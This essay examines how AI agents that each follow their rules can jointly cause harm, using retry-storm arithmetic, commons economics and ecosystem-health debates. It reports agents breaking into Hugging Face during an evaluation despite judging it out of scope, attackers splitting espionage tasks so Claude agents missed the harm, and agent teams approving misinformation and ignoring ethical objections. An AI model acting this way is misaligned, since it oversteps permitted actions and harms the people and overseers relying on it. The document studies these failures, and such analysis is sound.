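# Defining and Detecting Collective-Level Pathology in Populations of AI Agents

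## How acceptable actions can add up to a harmful whole

Collective-level pathology is a lasting, avoidable harmful state of a population of AI agents, or of something they share, that arises although every agent meets the standard its operators set for it. Such harm can arise simply because the effects of individually acceptable actions add up. An AI agent, such as a coding assistant that edits files and runs tests for an hour, is a program built on an AI model that observes, decides and acts over many steps towards a goal someone gave it. Ecologists have long disagreed about whether a medical word like "pathology" fits a population at all.

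Suppose a thousand agents use the same online service, which can answer 6,000 requests a minute. Each agent is allowed to send 10 new requests a minute, and each sends all 10. The service therefore receives 10,000 requests a minute and refuses 4,000 of them. No agent exceeded its limit, and nobody can say whose requests were the surplus ones.

Now suppose each agent resends its refused requests in the next minute, on top of its 10 new ones. The rule allows this because it counts only new requests. If it counted retries too, arrivals would stay at 10,000 a minute. With retries uncounted, 14,000 requests arrive in the second minute and the service refuses 8,000, so 18,000 arrive in the third. In the first minute there is only exhaustion, meaning that demand exceeds supply. From the second minute on there is also a runaway, because the refusals add to demand.

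The service's capacity and its backlog of unanswered requests are the agents' shared state, meaning anything that all of them draw on or change. A price, a reserve of money, or the current majority opinion in a discussion can also be shared state.

Something close to this has already happened to AI agents. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes how eleven copies of the coding agent Claude Code ran at once on April 15, 2026, through a single account with the model's provider. Three crashed partway through their work, although the provider had enough capacity to serve all eleven one after another. According to the paper, starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented the crashes.

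### Stocks, flows and loops

The unanswered requests form a stock, a quantity that carries over from one minute to the next. Each minute, 10,000 new requests flow in and 6,000 answered ones flow out, so the stock grows by 4,000.

Feedback exists when the level of a stock changes its own flows. Balancing feedback works against a change. For example, if every agent waits twice as long after each refusal, more refusals mean fewer retries per minute. Reinforcing feedback adds to a change, as when refusals cause retries and the retries cause more refusals. Donella Meadows writes in *Why Systems Surprise Us*, a chapter of the textbook *Thinking in Systems*, that balancing loops typically approach or hold an equilibrium, while reinforcing loops typically produce exponential growth.

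By that test, the example is so far a rather weak reinforcing loop. Each refused request comes back as one request, so the pile grows by the same 4,000 every minute. If new demand falls to 5,000, the pile shrinks by 1,000 a minute until the trouble is over. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter for engineers who run large services, works through almost the same arithmetic for a service that can handle 10,000 requests a second but receives 10,100, with retries adding 100, then 200, then 300. It adds that whether the trouble outlasts the overload depends on how much work the service does to refuse requests.

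Now suppose a refusal takes half as much work as an answer. If *A* requests arrive in a minute, with *A* between 6,000 and 12,000, the service can answer only 12,000 − *A* of them. At 7,000 arrivals, for example, it gives 5,000 answers and 2,000 refusals, and the refusals take as much work as 1,000 answers, which brings the total to its capacity of 6,000. Suppose also that the agents now send only 5,000 new requests a minute in total, well below capacity. The next minute's arrivals are those 5,000 plus the requests refused this minute, for a total of 2*A* − 7,000.

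Put 7,000 into that formula and 7,000 comes out. Any distance from 7,000 doubles every minute. Here is what follows two brief surges, one stopping just short of that point and one just past it:

| Minute | Arrivals after the smaller surge | Answered | Arrivals after the larger surge | Answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6,800 | 5,200 | 7,200 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 6,600 | 5,400 | 7,400 | 4,600 |
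| 3 | 6,200 | 5,800 | 7,800 | 4,200 |
| 4 | 5,400 | 5,400 | 8,600 | 3,400 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,200 | 1,800 |
| 6 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 13,400 | 0 |

The agents, the service and the new demand are identical in both cases. The only difference is 400 requests in the first minute.

### Two states, and the way back

A system has alternative stable states when it can settle into two or more lasting conditions under the same outside pressure. At 5,000 new requests a minute, this service can keep answering everybody or keep answering nobody. (Real agents eventually give up, so arrivals would level off somewhere.) *Key concepts* (Lenton, Abrams and colleagues, 2023) compares such a system to a ball that can rest in either of two valleys. In this example, the ridge between the valleys is at 7,000 arrivals.

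The ridge is at 12,000 minus the new demand, so more pressure lowers it. At 5,900 new requests a minute, a surge of just over 200 is enough to bring the service down, and at 6,000 there is no margin left. This is the tipping point, the level of pressure at which one stable state disappears and the system moves to the other without a push. Ecologists often call the move a regime shift or a critical transition, and Global Tipping Points (2023), a large review of the subject, distinguishes both terms from the tipping point.

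An overload is harder to reverse than to cause. At the end of the fifth minute of the larger surge, 8,400 refused requests are waiting to return. Cutting new demand from 5,000 to 4,000 doesn't help, since 12,400 requests then arrive and the service answers none. The backlog starts to shrink only if new demand falls below 1,800. A minute later the backlog has grown past 12,000 and won't clear even if every agent stops sending new requests, so somebody has to discard the waiting ones. This is hysteresis, which Global Tipping Points' *Glossary* (2023) defines as the dependence of a system's state on its history, so after a tipping point the pressure has to drop well below that level before the old state returns. Google gives the example of a service that is healthy at 10,000 requests a second and starts to collapse at 11,000. If only a tenth of its servers stay up, demand may have to fall to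 about 1,000 before the service recovers.

The assumption that a refusal takes half the work is invented, but the behaviour does not depend on that number. Engineers call it metastable failure. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) models a server at Amazon's cloud business that can answer 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. If up to 150 requests may queue, a ten-minute surge to 15 requests a second leaves the server stuck long after demand has returned to 5, but it recovers if the limit is 35. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) reviews hundreds of public incident reports and identifies 22 such failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them.

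Huang and colleagues also derive a load below which a system always recovers once the trigger has passed. It is the normal capacity divided by the largest factor by which the loop can multiply demand, then by the largest factor by which it can reduce capacity. If each request gets at most two retries, demand can triple, so even if refusing requests uses no capacity, the safe load for the service in the example is 2,000 requests a minute, a third of what it can handle. According to Huang and colleagues, operators knowingly run their systems above the safe load all the time because it is much more efficient.

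### What a check on one agent can show

In the first example, each of the 1,000 agents sent ten requests, received some refusals and sent the refused requests again. Retrying after a refusal is ordinary good practice, so a reviewer who checked the transcripts one at a time would pass every agent. The harm arises because the agents together sent 10,000 requests to a service that could handle only 6,000, and their retries then added to the load and caused more refusals. None of the transcripts contains the service's capacity, and the total number of requests can be found only by combining them.

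The limit should have been six for a thousand agents and three for two thousand, though it could have been higher if half of the two thousand were idle. How much one agent may acceptably do depends on how many others there are and what they are doing, so inspecting that agent alone cannot determine it.

A group of agents can fail even when each one actively tries to restore good conditions. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives each component of a system a measure of its distance from a good condition. For a server, this is the number of queued requests beyond what it can process in one step. For a program that retries requests, it is the number still pending above a cutoff. A component's own actions never increase its measure and, if it were left alone in a reasonable environment, would bring that measure to zero. But the retries lengthen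 the server's queue, and the server, busy answering old retries, stops clearing the pending requests. The paper proves that this type of failure requires a closed cycle of components in which each can push the next away from its good condition. Testing components one at a time cannot reveal such a cycle, but testing them in pairs can, without simulating the whole system. Whether a cycle leads to failure depends on the order in which things happen.

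Limits on individual agents can look sensible and still fail to prevent collective harm. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a cap on how often each attempt may retry still permits a storm of retries when many attempts fail together, and proposes a budget for the share of all traffic that retries may take up. Identical behavior can also cause problems. *ContinuityBench* (2026) describes programs that each wait exactly two seconds after a refusal, so they all come back at the same instant, meet the same limit and wait two seconds again. Some random variation in the waiting times breaks the cycle, though it is an unusual property to look for in an individual agent.

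Writers on AI safety have often made this general point in the past two years. In February 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* criticized developers for building and testing AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact, and listed feedback loops between adapting agents among the risks. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) separates the risks of a single agent from those that arise in local interactions, in groups and in whole populations. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that aligned agents, roughly those that reliably do what people intend, can still make up a misaligned collective. It also concedes that none of the studies it cites establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The arithmetic above avoids this gap because the agents' compliance is assumed, but it cannot establish how often real agents end up in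 such a position.

### Externalities and the commons

This problem also occurs outside software. Economists use the word externality for a cost that one party's choice imposes on others who had no say in it, an idea that Arthur Pigou made central to welfare economics in 1920. Extra requests in the example have this effect. When refusals use capacity and 10,000 requests arrive, the service answers 2,000, so one more request has about a one-in-five chance of being answered. It also reduces the total number of answers by one. The sender gains a fifth of an answer on average, while the other 999 agents lose 1.2 answers between them, or roughly a thousandth each. No agent would notice a loss that small, and sending the extra request makes sense for the sender.

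Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons" applies the same reasoning to a parable about herders who share an open pasture. Whoever adds an animal keeps all the profit but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so everyone keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin thought only private ownership or coercion could prevent this.

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes real communities that kept shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals in good order for centuries, with neither private owners nor a distant state in charge. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for instance, a rule from 1517 barred citizens from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Ostrom also recorded failures, so commons do not stay in good order automatically. Her cases show that Hardin's herders are a special case because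 they cannot talk to each other, make rules or catch cheats.

Which picture fits AI agents is an open question, and experiments in which agents share a resource are directly relevant to it. The request-and-retry example differs from both pictures because the thousand agents don't need a motive like that of Hardin's herders, who overgraze because they profit from it. The agents may also have no information that the service has a limit.

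### Why ecology

Ecologists are used to studying harm that no single actor is to blame for. In eutrophication, nutrients from many sources, each with a permit, turn a clear lake turbid, while the algae take up phosphorus as they normally do. To find out whether something is wrong, ecologists measure the lake. Some lakes have alternative stable states and hysteresis much like those in the table, and researchers have pushed whole lakes towards a tipping point to see whether any warning signs appeared first. Ecologists have also argued at length over whether an ecosystem can be sick, so anyone who wants to call a population of agents pathological can build on that debate instead of starting from scratch.

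Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, apply a population growth equation from ecology to misaligned agents that spread by breaking into computers. This danger is different because each agent is at fault individually, but one result is still relevant. When the agents collaborate, their population shrinks if it is below a critical size and grows if it is above that size, even if no single agent's abilities change. Tests on a small group therefore cannot guarantee that a larger one is safe.

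There are also good reasons to distrust the analogy. Unlike algae, agents are designed and given goals. A population of agents can double in a minute, and copies of one model may all make the same mistake at once. But operators can log every request an agent sends and can switch the agent off, which lake managers can't do with algae. Each borrowed idea therefore has to be tested against evidence from actual agents.

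The discussion begins with the problem of definition and ecologists' dispute over the concept of health. It then covers the evidence on exhaustion and runaway feedback among AI agents, the history of the lakes, and attempts to predict a collapse. The difficult task of turning a limit on the whole into a limit for each agent comes near the end because it depends on nearly everything before it.

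## What a definition of collective-level pathology has to specify

A definition of collective-level pathology should let two people who read the same logs agree on whether a population of agents is in a pathological state. It has to settle which agents belong to the population, what one agent may do, which shared quantity to measure, what to compare it with and over what period, and whether the agents could have avoided the harm. No published definition settles all of this, so the working definition below combines parts from several sources.

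### The parts

A definition has to specify the population first, because the other answers depend on it. In the running example, a thousand agents each send ten requests a minute to a service that can answer 6,000. The overload is avoidable if the population is all thousand agents, since the service could answer every request if each agent sent six. It is unavoidable if an investigator looks only at the 300 agents that belong to one company, because the other 700 send 7,000 requests a minute, which is already too many. The population can also be too wide. If it includes the owner of the service, who could always buy more servers, almost any overload counts as avoidable.

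The definition also has to specify how the members of a population interact. *Agentic Microphysics* treats the rules of interaction as part of the system under study. These rules cover who can send messages to whom, who sees which outputs and how soon, whether agents act in turn or all at once, what they remember, and which tools they have. Changing one of them, such as the retry rule, makes the same thousand agents a different population for this purpose.

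A collective-level pathology also requires that every agent meet an individual standard. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) discusses agents in simulated markets that end up dividing the trade among themselves although nobody told them to. According to the paper, each agent faithfully pursues its assigned goal, yet the outcome is at odds with what the designers intended. These agents all meet the standard "pursue your goal", but a competition authority might apply a stricter one. Somebody therefore has to write the standard down before anyone knows the outcome, and a reviewer has to be able to apply it to one agent's record alone. A reviewer could check "at most ten new requests a minute" this way, but checking "don't overload the service" would require everybody else's records too. The standard must also rule something out, because if agents may do anything, every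 avoidable harm they cause counts as a collective-level pathology and the term becomes useless.

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) point out in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that good behaviour by a system's components does not necessarily have a good effect on the whole. They conclude that effects on the whole must be assessed at that level, against the system's own goal. This requires a measurable shared state and a reference condition to compare it with. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) supply both in *Draining the Energy Commons*, for a simulated energy reserve that four agents share. Their reference level is half the reserve's capacity, where it refills fastest. For each round, they calculate the shortfall below that level as a fraction of the level, counting any surplus as zero. The gap is the average of these fractions over all rounds. If the capacity is 60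 kilowatt-hours, the reference level is 30, and a reserve that ends half the rounds at 15 and the other half at 30 has a gap of 0.25.

This measure can understate the damage from heavy use, which lowers the reserve's capacity and the reference level with it. If capacity dropped to 50, a reserve of 25 would show no gap, although 25 would have been too low at the start. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore always report the lost capacity alongside the gap. Choosing a reference condition is even harder when no formula supplies one, and ecologists have argued about it for decades.

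The definition also needs a time horizon. In the earlier table of two surges, the two cases look much alike in the second minute, but later one service recovers and the other fails. An open-ended horizon is no better than a short one, because one can always extend it until some harm appears. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* describes a hypothetical AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If transformers later did severe damage, anyone judging that system by its eventual consequences would have to call it misaligned, even if it had done exactly what its makers wanted.

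Avoidability separates pathology from scarcity. To test whether the depletion was avoidable, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what a single planner would do for the benefit of all four agents, given the same reserve and available actions. At their main setting, the planner kept the reserve at or above the reference level in every condition. The planner could choose only among simple policies in which the agents contribute, save and request the same fractions every round, but one sustaining policy is enough to prove that the depletion was avoidable. Failure to find one would have been weak evidence that it was unavoidable, because a more complex policy might still have sustained the reserve.

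However, an agent may be able to take an action that it is not permitted to take. The prompt asked the agents to limit how much of their own demand they switched off, whereas the planner only had to count it as a penalty. The working definition is stricter, requiring the alternative to consist of actions that would have met the standard. In the request example, the rule sets a maximum of ten and no minimum, so sending six is acceptable and the overload was avoidable. If the agents' tasks obliged them to send ten each, 4,000 refusals a minute would simply reflect a shortage. Even then, the growing pile of retries would be avoidable, because agents are not obliged to resend refused requests.

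### The working definition

Let *N* be the population together with its rules of interaction, and *S*(*i*) the set of behaviours that meet agent *i*'s individual standard. The shared state at time *t* is *x*(*t*), and *R* is the range of values that count as good under the reference condition. *T* is the number of periods in the horizon, and *d* is how many bad periods one is prepared to tolerate. The population *N* has a collective-level pathology over *T* if three conditions hold:

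1. The behaviour of every agent *i* lies in *S*(*i*).
2. *x*(*t*) lies outside *R* in more than *d* of the *T* periods.
3. Some other feasible combination of behaviours, each also in *S*(*i*), would have kept *x*(*t*) outside *R* for at most *d* periods.

Investigators must choose *N*, *S*, *x*, *R*, *T* and *d* before they look at the result. In the request example, let *x* be the backlog of refused requests, *R* any backlog up to 500, *T* an hour and *d* five minutes. All three conditions hold because the backlog reaches 4,000 in the first minute and keeps growing, every agent obeys the limit, and the backlog would have stayed at zero if each agent had sent six requests.

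The third condition concerns what the agents could have done together, since one agent sending no requests would only have reduced arrivals from 10,000 to 9,990. The condition also doesn't require that the agents caused the original problem. If a fire destroyed half the servers, the agents could still follow the rules and prevent the pile-up by sending three requests each, so an hour of growing backlog after the fire would qualify. Engineers treat metastable failures the same way.

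### Where the published definitions disagree

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues come closest to this. They use "system-level alignment failure" for cases where individually harmless actions combine through a shared environment into a harmful but avoidable course of events. Read strictly, "harmless" would exclude the overloaded service, because an extra request does the other agents a little harm while staying within the rules. The working definition therefore only requires each agent's behaviour to be acceptable.

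*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) takes its reference condition from the group itself. Its agents see which of two opinions every other agent supports and then pick one. "Collective misalignment" occurs when interaction leads the group away from its default, the opinion it would have settled on from an even split. An advantage of this definition is that researchers can find the default by starting the group evenly divided, without deciding which opinion is better. But the definition doesn't take harm into account. One of the hundred pairs of opinions is cats against dogs, and a group that moves away from its default on that question counts as misaligned even though it has hurt nobody. Worse, a group with a harmful default would count as misaligned if it moved to a better opinion.

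Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, propose an "Emergent Systemic Risk Horizon", the boundary beyond which the collective behaviour of interacting models becomes unstable even though each model remains aligned. They define an emergent systemic risk as a collective property that arises from interaction, cannot be found by evaluating single models, and makes the system less safe, reliable or accountable. The boundary's location should depend on who influences whom, how hard it is to follow the agents' reasoning, and how far their goals drift apart. They also suggest things to measure, such as the time an error takes to reach half the agents. They describe the framework as conceptual and have yet to run experiments. It has no reference condition or test of avoidability, so an unavoidable shortage might qualify as an emergent systemic risk. The instability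 criterion is also awkward because some of the worst collective states are very stable, such as a service that has stopped answering anybody and can stay that way indefinitely.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) starts from what the agents want. In miscoordination, agents that share an objective fail to achieve it. In conflict, agents with partly different objectives reach an outcome that could have been better for one of them without being worse for any other (in economics, an outcome off the Pareto frontier). The definition of conflict therefore includes a kind of avoidability. Collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition, such as sellers jointly keeping prices high. None of the three definitions requires agents to meet an individual standard, so agents that break every rule they have can still be in conflict.

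These schemes differ on how to classify the most familiar case, in which a group uses up a resource every member needs. Hammond and colleagues classify it as conflict, while Bisconti and colleagues, followed by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, classify it as miscoordination. The choice affects whether there is reason to wait for better models, because Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another, but warn that greater capability may make conflict and collusion worse. Under De Marzo and colleagues' standard, the case may not count as a failure, because a group that depletes the resource from every starting point is following its default.

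Here is how the definitions treat that case and the harmless change of pets:

| Term | What the present state is compared with | Agents drain a reserve they all need | Group settles on dogs, though its default is cats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System-level alignment failure | A level the same system can sustain | Yes, if avoidable | No |
| Collective misalignment | The group's choice from an even split | No, if it does so from every start | Yes |
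| Emergent systemic risk | Not specified | Yes, as miscoordination | No |
| Miscoordination, conflict, collusion | The agents' objectives, or wanted competition | Yes, as conflict | No |
| Working definition | A condition fixed in advance | Yes, if avoidable and every agent met its standard | No |

### Was the standard just too weak?

The main objection to the idea of collective-level pathology is that it excuses bad rules. Whoever set the limit of ten requests per agent could have multiplied it by a thousand agents and foreseen the overload. On this view, the standard for individual agents was too weak, and nothing distinctively collective went wrong.

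This is largely right about blame. Even if no agent is at fault, an operator may be, since it is careless to set a limit without counting the agents. But the right limit depends on how many agents there are, so somebody has to measure the population to discover that the standard was too weak.

The objection is stronger when the agents can foresee the harm. In the energy experiment, each agent's prompt included a warning that drawing heavily on the reserve could reduce future capacity for the whole group. Perhaps an agent that knows this and draws heavily anyway should fail any decent standard. This raises the old question in moral philosophy of whether an act that makes no noticeable difference can be wrong when many such acts together do great harm.

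In the classic example, from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a thousand torturers have one victim each, and each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end every victim is in severe pain. The torturers then change the arrangement so that each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anybody's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers and thinks they obviously act wrongly. He argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. A fuller version of the principle also requires each person to know the facts and believe that enough others will act the same way.

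Shelly Kagan's "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011) reaches a similar verdict from the expected effect of each act. If a butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever customers have bought 25, most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers a whole order. For a customer who can't tell which purchase that is, the expected effect of buying a chicken is a 1-in-25 chance of 25 more being ordered, or one chicken on average. Kagan thinks the torturers are in the same position. If we asked a victim after every turn of the switch how bad the pain was, the last answer would differ from the first, so the answer must have changed at some turn.

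Julia Nefsky's reply to Kagan, published the same year, disputes that step. She argues that "painful" is vague, so there need be no exact turn at which it starts to apply, just as no single lost hair makes a person bald. Mark Budolfson objects to the chicken calculation because real supply chains contain waste and spare stock, so the chance that one purchase changes an order may be far smaller than calculated.

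Nefsky's point has little force for the overloaded service, because requests come in whole numbers. In the version where refusals use capacity and new demand is 5,000 a minute, the threshold is exactly 7,000 arrivals. Suppose an agent knows only that the others' requests this minute are equally likely to total any number from 6,801 to 7,200. One extra request then has a 1-in-400 chance of raising the total from 7,000 to 7,001, which would make the service fail within 15 minutes. If the service stays down for an hour, about 300,000 requests go unanswered, so the expected loss from that one request is about 750 answers. Budolfson's point does apply, because the expected loss is zero if total arrivals are certain to stay below 6,000. An agent can't tell whether its request is harmless or could bring the service down unless somebody tells it how loaded the service is.

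If operators wrote Parfit's principle into the individual standard, agents that knowingly joined in a collective harm would fail it. Condition 1 would then not hold, and collective-level pathology would be limited to cases where the agents lacked the relevant facts. That would be progress, but a reviewer could not apply the rule to one agent's transcript, and the agents could not use it to decide which of them should hold back. For Parfit, the group that does the harm is the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. When 4,000 of 10,000 requests are surplus, any 400 of the 1,000 agents fit that description.

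### Judging the agents apart from the outcome

People can misapply even a clear standard by working backwards from the damage. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* warns against inferring misalignment from outcomes, because an aligned system can do harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to do none. If people may call any bad result "unintended" after the fact, they can blame every failure on misalignment and nobody can test the claim. The paper draws a comparison with negligence law, where courts judge an act by what was knowable at the time, and proposes specifying the target in advance.

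The same caution applies to a population. A harmful outcome for the group shows neither that some agent misbehaved nor that all of them behaved well, so condition 1 needs separate evidence. That evidence is scarce, since the studies the paper cites did not first establish that their agents were fully aligned. The working definition requires only that each agent met a stated standard, which is less than full alignment. Logs are enough to check a rule like ten requests a minute, but not a standard like "behaves ethically".

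In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. One of them reasoned that this was "outside intended scope" but that its peers were doing it. An agent that recognises an action as out of scope and takes it anyway fails its individual standard, so this was not a collective-level pathology, even if the group contributed to it.

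*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a survey by Anderson, argues that safety properties often fail to carry over from agents to groups. It includes a different kind of boundary case. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that a hacking group had used them for espionage by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces. Agents that see only one piece may well pass an individual check. But people intended the harm and arranged for the agents not to notice it, so "misuse" is a better word than "pathology".

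*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers the most relevant comparison of the same models alone and in groups. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic. They used twelve tasks in which a business goal conflicts with ethics. Ten are consulting jobs modelled on cases in which US federal agencies took action. In one, the task is to raise a regional bank's profits, and the real case involved discriminatory lending. The other two are software jobs, one on a news recommender that gets more views if it promotes fake stories and one on a hospital system that saves money if it leaves possible cases of sepsis untreated.

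Either a single agent or an "AI organization" did each job. The organization consisted of agents in different roles working towards a common goal. To make the comparison fairer, the single consultant also got the list of roles and had to simulate a discussion among them. A grading model scored the consulting proposals from 1 to 7 against principles from the constitution. The software tasks had direct measures, such as the share of sepsis cases missed.

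With Claude Opus 4.1, organizations did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. In the consulting tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics. Part of this gap came from refusals, which get a perfect ethics score, but without them it was still 2.27 points. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also scored single agents higher, with an average of 0.72 compared with 0.38 for organizations on a scale from 0 to 1. The grading model had put these averages at 0.85 and 0.42, so it probably exaggerated the difference somewhat.

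The transcripts suggest how this happened. Managers split up the job, and agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections or web searches, did them without considering the ethics of the whole job. Some agents did raise concerns by email, but others ignored them and then dropped them from later messages. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague approved it despite having written a more balanced method.

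Does this count as collective-level pathology? Only in part, I think the evidence allows one to say, if at all.

An agent that only ran web searches may have met any reasonable standard, but one that approved a plan to spread misinformation, or one that cut off a colleague for objecting, did not. Shen and colleagues scored the finished products, not each member's contribution, so we cannot use their results to tell these cases apart. The results do show that a model's good behaviour on a whole task does not guarantee good behaviour when several copies divide that task.

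The effect also varies widely between the five models, all from 2025. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethical gap on a scale from 0 to 1 shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consulting tasks and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. In the news task, the newer model behaved better both alone and in organizations, but the gap stayed at 0.142. Claude Sonnet 4 had gaps about as large as Opus 4.1's, while the two GPT models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics in both arrangements, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, so it is a poor test of organizations.

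The human raters were crowdworkers, so their agreement with the grading model reflects lay opinion rather than expert judgment. A study that fit the working definition more closely would write a standard for each role, score every member's messages and work against the standard for that member's role, and only then look at what the organization produced.

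## Ecosystem health: how ecologists defined it and why critics reject it

Ecosystem health is the disputed idea that a lake, forest or grassland can be well or ill, much as an organism can. Ecologists who use it, like anyone who calls a population of AI agents pathological, have to explain what is wrong with a system whose parts all behave normally, and what a good condition would look like.

The Scottish physician and geologist James Hutton described the Earth as a superorganism in 1788, and the American conservationist Aldo Leopold wrote about "land sickness" in the 1940s. *Does environmental science crowd out non-epistemic values?* (Gillette, Inkpen and DesRoches, 2021) dates the modern idea of ecosystem health to the late 1980s, when environmental scientists wanted something like a doctor's diagnostic manual. Earlier managers had often tried to restore a "natural" list of species. Under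 the new approach, scientists assessed whether an ecosystem could still perform functions such as cycling nutrients and recovering from damage.

### Signs of distress

Rapport (1995), in *Ecosystem Health*, lists symptoms of an unhealthy ecosystem. On land, they include fewer species, nutrients leaching out of the soil, less plant growth, the spread of exotic species, wider swings in population sizes, more disease and smaller dominant organisms. The symptoms in lakes and seas are the same, except that nutrients and plant growth increase. Rapport and two colleagues named this set of symptoms the "ecosystem distress syndrome" in 1985.

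An ecosystem can be unhealthy before any symptom appears, so Rapport also recommends measuring how quickly and completely it recovers from ordinary disturbances. He cites a study of semi-arid grasslands in which stressed areas recovered from drought more slowly than unstressed ones. He judges whether an unusual state is unhealthy by whether the change has impaired what the ecosystem provides, such as clean water or fish.

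### Vigour, organisation and resilience

In 1992, the ecological economist Robert Costanza proposed measuring an ecosystem's health as a single number, the product of its vigour, organisation and resilience. *What is a healthy ecosystem?* (Costanza and Mageau, 1999) explains how one might measure each factor.

Vigour is the system's activity. The usual measure is gross primary production, the amount of carbon that plants and algae fix by photosynthesis.

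Organisation depends on how many kinds of species there are and how specialised their exchanges are. Costanza and Mageau favour a measure called average mutual information, which the ecologist Robert Ulanowicz adapted to food webs. Let *T*(*i*,*j*) be the flow of food from species *i* to species *j*, *T* the sum of all flows, *O*(*i*) everything that leaves *i*, and *I*(*j*) everything that enters *j*. Then

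AMI = Σ [*T*(*i*,*j*)/*T*] × log [*T*(*i*,*j*) × *T* / (*O*(*i*) × *I*(*j*))].

Suppose two prey species each supply 50 units of food to two predators. If each predator eats a different prey species, you can work out which predator ate a unit of food from the prey it came from, and AMI is 1 (using base-2 logarithms). If both predators eat both prey equally, knowing the prey doesn't help you identify the predator, and AMI is 0.

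Ecologists define resilience either as the time a system takes to recover from stress or as the largest stress from which it can recover. Costanza and Mageau combine the two into one figure by dividing the largest stress by the recovery time.

The choice between these measures can change which of two lakes is rated healthier. In the invented example below, vigour is in grams of carbon per square metre per day and organisation is on a scale from 0 to 1. For resilience, the more resilient lake scores 1 and the other scores a proportional fraction.

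| | Clear lake | Green lake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vigour | 1 | 2 |
| Organisation | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Recovery time after a storm | 20 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Largest phosphorus pulse it can recover from | 40 kg | 20 kg |
| Health, if resilience means fast recovery | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Health, if resilience means surviving a large pulse | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Health, if resilience means pulse divided by time | 0.6 | 0.8 |

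The green lake ranks as healthier than the other, then less healthy, then healthier again, though neither lake has changed. Combining the two definitions doesn't settle which lake is healthier, because the lakes then tie on resilience and the green one scores higher on vigour.

Vigour is an awkward measure of a lake's health. If fertiliser triples a lake's productivity, halves its organisation and leaves its resilience unchanged, the product of the three rises by half, though Rapport would count the extra algae as a symptom. Costanza and Mageau also regard human-caused enrichment as unhealthy, because it shortens the life of the clear-water system. They call systems with plenty of activity but little organisation "eutrophic" and look for a balance between the factors.

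To find that balance, Costanza and Mageau plot a food web's organisation against its redundancy, meaning its spare pathways, with both scaled by total flow. In a trial with six estuaries, the fairly pristine Kromme in South Africa plotted as healthier than the polluted Swartkops. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because they already knew which estuary was polluted and had no separate measure of health to check the plot against. They also expect the healthy region to differ between types of system, so an estuary and a patch of open ocean need different standards.

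### Distance from an undisturbed site

James Karr's index of biotic integrity, published in 1981, rates a stream by comparing it with similar streams that humans have disturbed little, so it doesn't rely on a general theory of health. The original version uses twelve measures of the fish, such as the number of species, the share of top predators and the share of fish with tumours or damaged fins. Each measure scores 5 if it is close to the value expected in a little-disturbed stream, 3 if it deviates somewhat and 1 if it deviates strongly. The total ranges from 12 to 60.

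Lackey (2001) reports in *Values, Policy, and Ecosystem Health* that Karr and his colleague Ellen Chu reserve "integrity" for ecosystems with little or no human influence, and use "health" for the preferred state of places that people have modified, such as farmland. A well-kept wheat field may therefore be healthy even though it has lost its integrity. Researchers can check Karr's index by going back to the reference stream, which is an advantage over the product of three factors. However, showing that a stream ought to resemble that reference takes a separate argument.

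### What the critics object to

The British zoologist Peter Calow argued in 1992 that health implies an optimum state which a system can defend. The human body keeps its temperature near 37°C because ancestors who lost control of it left fewer offspring. Lakes don't reproduce, so natural selection has given them no function and no set point from which a change could be a departure. O'Neill, in *Is It Time to Bury the Ecosystem Concept?*, adds that ecological systems may operate far from equilibrium, which makes it hard to treat them as machines with a normal setting. The biologists Wicklum and Davies concluded in 1995, in words that Lackey quotes: "Health and integrity are not inherent properties of ecosystems."

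It is also hard to identify what is supposed to be healthy. Lackey points out that an ecosystem, unlike a doctor's patient, has no boundaries until somebody specifies a problem, such as the decline of salmon.

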